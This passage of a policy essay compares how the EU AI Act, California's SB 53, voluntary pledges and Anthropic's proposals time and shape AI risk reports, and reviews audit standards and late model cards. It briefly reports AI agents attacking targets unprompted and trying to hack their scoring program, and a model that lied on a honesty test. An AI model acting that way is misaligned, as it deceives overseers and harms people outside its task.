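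The AI Office does get some earlier information. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which for a planned training run could be months before release. A first-time signatory must also have its safety framework approved internally at least two weeks before release and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approval. The Office can learn from these documents that a powerful model is coming and how the company plans to evaluate it, but not how dangerous the model turned out to be.

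The Code is stricter about changes after release. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the model's original justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before users get the new version. It then has five business days from approving the update to give the AI Office access to the updated report. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe" to an existing model. A public card that is never revised after launch would soon be less current than such a report.

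The Code requires much less disclosure to the public. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company that relied on the Code alone could argue that its model needed no public summary. A published summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but signatories may remove sensitive commercial information, and the Code sets no separate date for publication.

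### What the AI Office can do with it

The AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. They belong to the European Commission, which acts through the AI Office. It can:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require access to the model for that purpose
- require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk
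- require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information or ignores one of these demands can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

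These powers create consequences that the voluntary pledges lacked, though mostly after release. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before release, so a company can go ahead if the Office doesn't respond. A late Model Report also doesn't automatically breach the Act, because the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance and not the law itself. A company that reported late would lose some of its evidence of compliance, and the Office could demand the information directly.

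A company has a reason to be careful when deciding whether to release a model if it knows the AI Office may read its report the next week and demand changes the week after. Recalling a model is least useful when its weights are already public. If people can reach the model only through the company's servers, a recall would work, but people would already have been exposed to the model for some time.

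### Models in use before release

Some risks arise before a model is released, so reporting on them should not wait for the release date. A developer's staff may use a model for months before anyone else can, and during that time it may have access to the company's code and computers. Thieves could also steal its weights. According to Brittney Ball, one event that changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the program scoring their performance. Agents could do such damage even if the public had no access to the model behind them.

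SB 53 covers this period through a provision separate from its public reporting requirement. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The maximum penalty for failing to send one is the same as for failing to publish a transparency report.

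California already has a regulator that receives confidential information before release, but that information may lack detail. SB 53 sets no minimum length for the summaries developers submit, so a developer could write only that it had assessed its internal models and found the risk low. The law also gives the regulator no power to stop internal use or postpone a release.

The EU Code is weaker on this point. Signatories promise to weigh risks throughout development and use, but they only have to submit a Model Report when they release a model, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own research would never have to submit one. If the company does release the model, its report must describe how it has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, but the AI Office would learn about months of internal use only after it had happened.

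One remedy is to have developers report on a regular schedule, as with Anthropic's Risk Reports and SB 53's summaries. Outsiders can easily tell when a scheduled report is late, and a company can't avoid one by calling a model experimental or never releasing it. However, a developer could finish a model the day after a report and use it for months before the next one.

Tying the report to internal use would close that gap, but the law would have to define when internal use begins. A training run produces many intermediate versions, and researchers try them out constantly. A rule that counted every trial would overwhelm the regulator with reports, while one that counted only company-wide access could miss a small team using the model to design its successor, the use that worries many people most. Anthropic's policy combines both methods, but a law that copied it would need a trigger that did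 not depend on the company's judgement.

### The Anthropic bill and Amodei's proposals

Anthropic has proposed federal rules twice this autumn, and the two versions differ considerably. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it turned proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June into legal language. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described those proposals as a call for binding audits of frontier models.

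The draft makes the Commerce Department the regulator and requires outside evaluators to examine the largest developers' models every 180 days, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Developers may pay the evaluators if the payment doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The scale of harm required mirrors SB 53's. Commerce could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, at first for 45 days.

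A rule based on the calendar leaves a gap. If an evaluation every 180 days were the only trigger, a developer could release a model the week after one and not face another for almost six months. The 72-hour deadline also starts only when the evaluator finishes, rather than when the danger appears.

Critics focused on who would evaluate models and how hard it would be to block one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In court, Commerce would have to make its own case, because the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh how a suspension would harm the developer, its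 users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft would also override state frontier laws, including SB 53, and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Hashim did credit it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

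Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's fear of a capricious executive branch that has already targeted the company. An administration that could read confidential reports early and stop a product could use a safety finding to punish a company it disliked. Independent courts guard against that, which is a reason to involve a judge. But that protection doesn't seem to require evaluators who certify themselves, or a judge who hears about the harm from only one of the two possible mistakes.

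Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the draft bill didn't include everything the company wanted to see in law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite the language on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino had addressed marginal complaints and missed the bill's central problem.

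On November 30, six weeks after the leak, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the frontier. The law would require a risk assessment whenever a company started developing a new model or tried to deploy one internally, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). A federal agency or a licensed third party would audit the company, and independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to check its safety practices. The government would block new models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

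These proposals answer two of the main complaints about the October draft. The outside auditors would need a government licence, and federal law would mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The proposals also move the first assessment from the end of a model's development to the beginning. Because the model wouldn't exist yet, this assessment would be partly a forecast, but it could state in advance which results would stop the project.

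The speed limit could give auditors time, which the EU Code doesn't. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a good reason to distrust voluntary waits, and it also supports a legal requirement for independent review of the evidence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the November essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because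 Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. If that is right, officials would still learn from early reports what they were facing, but a review lasting a few weeks would not be enough.

### One release under four sets of rules

This example uses the same hypothetical developer, with revenue above $500 million and a new model due out on March 1, 2027. It has made the White House and Seoul pledges, signed the EU Code and released earlier models, so its safety framework is already in place. It sends California its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. The last column is filled in as if Amodei's proposals were already law.

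| Date | White House and Seoul pledges | SB 53 | EU Code and AI Act | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2026: training starts | Nothing | Nothing | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | Risk assessment, subject to outside audit |
| November 17: training ends | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days begins before the model can help build its successor |
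| December 1: staff start using the model | Nothing | Nothing that day | Nothing | Risk assessment before use begins |
| December 31: the quarter ends | Nothing | Confidential summary of any internal-use assessment, to the Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Nothing new |
| March 1, 2027: release | Public report promised, with no date | Transparency report, to the public | Full or interim Model Report, to the AI Office | Risk assessment of the released model |
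| March 22 | Nothing | Nothing | Last day for the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepted a delay | Nothing new |
| September 1 | Nothing | Nothing that day | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | Nothing new |

California, which allows the shortest public report, gets the first document about the model's risks, two months before release. This timing depends on the developer's schedule, and the document might be only one reassuring sentence. The AI Office gets the strongest evidence but may not see it until three weeks after launch.

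Suppose the developer's testers find in January that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. Under the pledges, SB 53 and the Code, the developer doesn't have to send those test results to anyone outside the company before March 1. Its own framework may require it to act on the results, and an employee might report the developer if it doesn't. Under Amodei's proposals, embedded evaluators could see the results in January, when the developer could still add safeguards or postpone the launch. A 60-day wait would prevent the developer from using the model to help build its successor until January 16, and a 90-day wait would extend that to February 15.

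### Capacity, secrecy and delay

A regulator that receives a report early still needs people who can understand it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem in comments on a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

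A fixed review period, which the regulator could extend once if it put specific questions to the developer, would give the regulator time to review while limiting delays. Without a deadline, an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model indefinitely. The regulator would also have to review only a small share of AI companies, since the institute counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States. The institute thinks that, at this scale, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

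Secrecy is a harder problem. If officials overlook a weak test in a confidential report, no academic or rival company can point it out, and the public has to trust that somebody competent looked. Officials who work closely with a few companies may also come to share the companies' view of what is normal. The EU Code is open to the secrecy objection because it requires a public summary only under certain conditions.

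The objection doesn't apply to a rule that requires both documents. A developer that releases a model in California and Europe must already give the public a transparency report and the AI Office a Model Report, and an official with both could check whether the public one was misleading. Confidential reporting does the most harm where it replaces publication. When added to a required public report, it gives the regulator material that the developer would have withheld from the public anyway.

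Developers lose money, and possibly their lead, while they hold back a finished model. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Users would also have to wait, including people who would use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers do. Still, Anthropic has just accepted some of these drawbacks voluntarily. It put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused general release of new advanced models. OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship, according to Deutscher.

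A voluntary delay puts a careful company at a disadvantage to its rivals, while a legal review period would apply to every developer in the market. It wouldn't bind developers abroad who stayed out, which is a serious objection to a delay of years but a much weaker one to a delay of a few weeks. Officials could also do much of the review while the developer was still testing. If they had read the early results in January, they would need less time with the final report in late February, and might need none if the later tests had shown nothing new.

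## The case for content standards and outside review

Officials learn little from even an early report if the developer chose its contents and judged the results itself. The forty words that might satisfy SB 53 would be no more informative if published in January instead of on release day. Some critics of the current rules therefore care less about the date than about having outside parties decide what a system card must contain and check it.

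### Who writes the standards

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. In Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group argues that companies that write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance will drift towards weak rules, even if everyone involved means well, because a company that slows down loses ground to rivals that don't.

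That pressure can affect how a company interprets its test results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls as a result. But a reader of a card that reports a model falling just short of a threshold can't tell how much the pressure affected that finding.

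A company that writes a rule can also decide what the rule covers. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher doubts that auditors alone would fix this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and left its more detailed commitments in its voluntary policy. The framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. Anthropic may only have been exercising ordinary legal caution, but the audit would be just as uninformative.

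In American financial accounting, a nonprofit with technical expertise, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that auditors apply to public companies, rather than the companies themselves. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Gallagher wants something similar for AI. That would keep policymakers from setting the technical standards, as Dean Ball wants, without leaving AI companies to set their own.

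The accounting comparison is a better argument for common reporting rules than for common capability thresholds. Two competent accountants with the same invoices should arrive at similar totals because both are counting money, but nobody has an equivalent unit for how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A standards board for AI could therefore probably settle what a company must disclose about a test long before it could settle how much danger is acceptable.

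### Licensed regulators and independent auditors

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposed that private regulators set technical standards, rather than legislators or the AI companies themselves. Hadfield and Clark returned to the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by which time Clark had co-founded Anthropic. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators, which could be businesses or nonprofits. AI companies would buy regulation from one of them. Each regulator would choose its own methods, such as red-teaming or benchmarks, and would keep its licence only if it could show that those methods achieved the government's outcomes.

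The licence is meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency, as Charlie Bullock predicted evaluators would under Anthropic's draft bill. It works best where the government can measure the outcome. One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is consumers' access to bank credit, which officials could check every year. AI catastrophes are much harder to use as a measure, because a lax regulator might oversee a decade of releases without one and look successful. The government would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often a regulator's tests missed an ability that users later found. It could collect that evidence only if somebody had recorded the tests in detail.

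*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system. Developers could opt in to certification by a licensed private body. Those that earned a certificate would get a safe harbor, a form of legal protection, which the body could revoke if they broke the rules. The weakness is that a developer with something to hide could choose not to take part.

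Neither scheme exists yet, but some researchers are working out what an audit of an AI company should involve. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, and its donors included current and former employees of frontier AI companies. It studies standards and policy but doesn't carry out audits. Brundage expects accounting and testing firms or new startups to do that, and thinks corporate customers, insurers and investors may demand audits even if no law requires them.

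Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an audit as a check of a company's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. They propose four assurance levels:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them.
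- **Level 2**, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more non-public information and has them examine the company as a whole.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A card that stated the level of an outside review would be more useful than one that only mentioned the review. "Independently tested" could mean that an evaluator sent the model questions for a few days, or that a team interviewed staff and read internal records. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that some companies didn't name their evaluators.

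Brundage and colleagues also treat financial auditing as a warning. Auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and they connect such failures to audit firms' reliance on a few large clients for most of their revenue. AI auditors would find this reliance hard to avoid because there are few frontier developers to audit. The paper's remedies include cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, disclosure of financial ties, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would provide accreditation and funding, so that evaluators would depend less on the companies they assess.

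Developers are about to hire auditors without any of this in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on December 6 that AI labs had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, so they will choose their auditors before the control standards are due. A month earlier, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the White House accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter accreditation, but the accounting scandals show why the question matters.

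### A minimum list of contents

Auditors and ordinary readers need to know what a complete report looks like. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, written with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, range from the threat a test is meant to measure to how the company interpreted the result. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the complete one. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can't properly scrutinise a report that falls short on any criterion.

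STREAM covers only how tests are reported. A developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get top marks, but readers would then have enough information to see that the test was poor.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of information that a company might give outside evaluators without publishing it. At the minimal level, evaluators receive brief assertions about the company's own tests, including whether any internal results conflict. The substantial level adds the method, sample size and confidence intervals, and the comprehensive level adds full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts. The paper also discusses how long evaluators need. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet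 4.5 had about a week.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a tool that collects published results and shows readers what is missing. The tool covers 5,816 models and about 100,000 results. Of the model and benchmark combinations it checked, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. Most of these are ordinary capability benchmarks, and the missing settings are often technical, such as the maximum length of an answer, so the figures are better evidence of the field's reporting habits than of the quality of the sections of system cards that cover dangers.

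The three proposals overlap enough to suggest a minimum list of what to report about any dangerous-capability test. The table applies this list to the hypothetical developer whose model solved 48% of its hacking tasks, just under the company's 50% threshold. All the entries are invented.

| Item | What the card might report |
|---|---|
| Version tested | A version three weeks older than the released model, which had further training |
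| Elicitation | One attempt at each task, with standard hacking tools but no web access |
| Sample size | 96 of 200 tasks solved, or 48% (95% confidence interval: 41% to 55%) |
| Human baseline | Eight security professionals averaged 61% on 40 randomly chosen tasks, with an hour for each |
| Result fixed in advance as alarming | 50% or more, registered with an outside body before testing |
| Safeguards tested | Refusal training switched on; no attempt to get around it |
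| Unreported tests | Two other hacking tests, one withheld for security reasons |
| Who reviewed the work | One outside evaluator, who had the transcripts for five days; one staff scientist disagreed with the conclusion |

The developer could still conclude that the model had reached no threshold, but a reader would now have good reasons to doubt it, because the confidence interval includes the threshold and several other entries suggest the score is too low.

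Developers often keep training a model after the safety tests, so the tested version may be weaker than the released one. Under STREAM, a company that tested only an earlier version has to estimate how much that version's abilities differ from those of the released model.

Elicitation can raise a score enough to change the conclusion. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with more time, additional software to organise its work and the best of five answers counted. Human experts in the example average 62%, so the model looks clearly worse than an expert in the first test and about as good in the second.

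Without a **human baseline**, a reader who learns that a model scored 60% on a biology test can't tell whether a student would get 30% or 90%. The card should also describe the people tested, because companies use "expert" loosely, and people with little time or motivation may do badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. Good baselines cost money, but STREAM allows a developer without one to explain why and offer another comparison. A developer of a weaker model can compare it with a more capable model.

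A company needs to decide in advance what result would be alarming, so that it can't change the threshold after seeing the score. Karnofsky's account shows why it might want to. If it had registered a limit of 50% with an outside body, it could still argue afterwards that 52% was acceptable, but it would have to do so openly. Preregistration is rare. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a preregistered plan for any of the 635 benchmarks in their collection.

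Safeguards affect what a test measures. A low score with safeguards on may mean only that the model refused to answer, and an attacker who bypassed the refusals would get more out of the model. Testing without safeguards comes closer to measuring the model's underlying ability but doesn't show how well the safeguards work. Developers should ideally test both ways, and they can't assume which score will be higher. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored better.

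A company that runs ten tests and publishes only the four most reassuring can mislead readers without writing anything false. STREAM requires a company to describe other important evidence, but not to list every test. A full list, with some results withheld where necessary, would make selective reporting harder. At the least, a company could tell outside evaluators whether its own results contradict theirs, as OpenAI did for METR.

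A system card should name its outside reviewers, so that readers can judge whether they were independent and competent, and report what they saw and for how long. STREAM also requires a report to state how much time the company's own staff had to consider the results before release, which in some past cases was only hours or days, and to describe any notable disagreement.

### When zero out of thirty is not reassuring

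Sample size is the easiest item on the list to supply, and leaving it out can make a weak result look strong. Suppose a card reports that a model had "no success" at tasks involved in making a virus more dangerous. If the model failed all 30 of 30 independent tasks, its true success rate could still be well above zero.

Call the true success rate *p*. The model fails any one task with probability 1 − *p*, and fails all 30 with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which 30 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

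(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So the model might succeed at up to about 9.5% of such tasks. With 10 tasks and no successes, the limit would be about 26%. The testers would need 299 failures in a row to bring the limit below 1%. "No success" accurately summarizes all three results, so a reader who isn't given the number of tasks can't tell them apart.

A 9.5% rate could matter a great deal because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 9.5% chance of working, 20 attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success.

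The 9.5% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 30 tasks were really six problems, each worded in five ways, the testers would have learned little more than from six tasks, for which the limit is about 39%. A larger sample can't make up for weak elicitation. A model tested without the tools it needs could fail 3,000 tasks and still be dangerous once someone supplies those tools.

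### Ageing, hazards and box-ticking

People who oppose detailed standards worry that the standards would soon be out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that named a particular biology benchmark might require companies to keep running it years after every model had passed.

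Most of the minimum list avoids this problem because it leaves the choice of test open. Whatever test a company runs in 2030, readers will want to know which version of the model was tested and how many tasks the test included. The human baseline requirement may become outdated sooner, because a comparison with experts is less informative once models routinely beat them. McCaslin and colleagues labelled their standard version 1 and expect to revise it. A standards board could likewise revise an official list without waiting for a legislature. Even supporters of flexible rules see a need for more outside checking. Scott Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's approach in the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, but say California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

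Another worry is that a detailed report could help an attacker. Some items on the list, such as the number of tasks and the name of the reviewer, carry little risk. Example questions, elicitation methods and ways around safeguards are more dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a company black out the name of a pathogen or the steps of a procedure in a sample question, as long as readers can still see how hard the question is. If the company has to leave out something more important, it can show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the card.

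Outside evaluators could also leak what they see. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing protections from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically and rooms where evaluators read documents on site. These measures take staff time, and readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Those drawbacks are acceptable when a company withholds a few sensitive details, but if it withheld most of its report and offered an evaluator's statement instead, the public would have little to check.

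The risk of box-ticking is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues warn that financial auditors can concentrate on procedure and miss bigger problems, and that the public wrongly believes a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud. A company could likewise report every required item for a test that was far too easy.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make empty answers harder to give by replacing vague questions with specific ones. A company can answer "How did you develop the test?" with generalities, but it is harder to be vague when asked whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Reuel and colleagues' tool shows which fields are blank and scores how complete each benchmark's documentation is. It sets no pass mark and publishes no ranking, so the only penalty for leaving a field blank is that readers can see the gap and the lower score.

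Neither approach can detect a badly chosen test that a company has described honestly. Someone has to read the entries together, notice that the tasks were too easy or the time too short, and have the authority to ask for a better test. An outside reviewer could do that, and a published list of minimum contents would strengthen the reviewer's position. Without one, the reviewer has to negotiate with the company over what to see, often while depending on it for access and future work.

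## Does a late report matter? Evidence from delayed cards

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a leading model to the public weeks before publishing its card. Outsiders can therefore compare what users knew at launch with what each company told them later.

The table counts from the day people outside the company could first use the model. It includes two OpenAI releases that came with a card on the same day.

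| Release | Open to outside users | First card | Gap in days | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 | Same document |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ("research preview") | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | 0 | Same document |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ("experimental") | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 | Dangerous-capability results on April 28 (34 days); technical report in late June (about 90 days) |
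| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 | Same document |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 0 | Same document |

The Grok 4 row is the least certain. August 20 is the "last updated" date on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), so xAI may have posted an earlier version. But TIME wrote on August 29 that xAI had still not released a safety report for the model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

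Google launched the model on March 25 as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental". *Google Introduces Its Most Advanced AI Model Yet* (Waters, 2025) reported that people could use it immediately through Google AI Studio, the company's site for developers, or with a $20-a-month subscription. Within days, Google also made it available to the hundreds of millions of people who use Gemini for free.

Reporters soon asked where the card was. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that it still hadn't appeared. In the meantime Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, had told TechCrunch that Google hadn't published a card because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one at the production launch, after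 getting feedback from a limited rollout. Doshi also said that Google had already run safety tests.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, while the model was still a preview. The card, seven pages and a cover, compared the model with its rivals on twelve capability benchmarks. It gave the safety results in five rows, each showing a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Text answers broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but the card did not give the rate itself. Google mentioned its Frontier Safety Framework evaluations, which are meant to catch dangerous capabilities, in a single bullet point without results, and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

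Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said the report gave so little information, so late, that it was impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) also relayed a complaint that Google hadn't mentioned its framework. The report did mention it, but only in a bullet point without supporting results, which does little to address the complaint.

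Google added the missing results on April 28 and revised the card again in May. The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, though it came closer in hacking than earlier models had. It solved 4 of 12 challenges pitched at an experienced security professional, and its overall hacking performance passed an alert threshold, which Google sets well below the critical level to give early warning. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on its safeguards.

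None of the results were alarming enough that an earlier card would obviously have stopped the release. But they were useful only briefly. Google labelled the next version of the model 05-06, for May 6, 42 days after the March model launched. People using the March model had its detailed test results for only about the last 8 of those days.

### The lawmakers' letter

On August 29, 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had signed at the Seoul summit, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and members of the devolved legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) demands that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say which governments and outside groups tested each model, and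 when.

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quoted Google's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Google also told reporters that its models undergo rigorous checks as part of development, including by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But it then told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March 25 release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers but gave no dates for their work.

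The Seoul text sets no date for reports on individual models, which weakens the accusation that Google published too late. The lawmakers had a stronger case about outside testing. Signatories had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risk. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* points out that Google didn't do so even when reporters asked directly. Under the pledge, Google could have answered that it hadn't yet given the model to the institute. It took five months to answer, and by then it had replaced the March model.

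The letter's argument is about precedent and who decides when a model counts as released. The letter doesn't allege that anyone was harmed during the 22 days.

### Tested late, or published late?

When the first card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for what it left out (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google might not have finished its safety tests before releasing the model, or even by mid-April, or it might have finished them and chosen to hold the results until every user had access.

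When a model is released without a card, outsiders can't tell whether the company is late to publish results it had before deciding to release, or late to run the tests. In the second case, the company made that decision without the results, so its leadership is as uninformed as the public.

Google always said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 before release. But in its April 2 statement it mentioned only development and assurance evaluations, which are routine checks on things like hate speech and dangerous advice, and not the dangerous-capability tests. In the April card, Google listed those tests among activities "held prior to release". In the May version, it dropped that phrase, wrote only that it had conducted evaluations, and moved the dangerous-capability tests to a separate section. There it explained that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, had made it confident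 that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

The May text, together with the late handover to the UK institute, suggests that Google released the model based on routine checks and an older model's results, and finished at least some of the dangerous-capability tests afterwards. The wording may also have changed only because someone tidied up a sentence. Google gave no dates for those tests in the card, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

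If that is what happened, Google was following its own method. It sets each alert threshold far enough below the critical level that, if a model stays under the threshold, no successor should pass the critical level before the next scheduled tests. Google therefore tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, but not necessarily before every release. The method relies on abilities growing fairly smoothly.

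The forecast held for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed below every critical level but used up part of the safety margin in hacking. By November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that the new model had solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, apparently from the same set of which Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 4. It solved none of 13 newer, harder challenges from start to finish, and Google judged it still below the critical level. Even so, the rise from 4 to 11 in under eight months makes a forecast from the previous generation seem a weak basis for a release.

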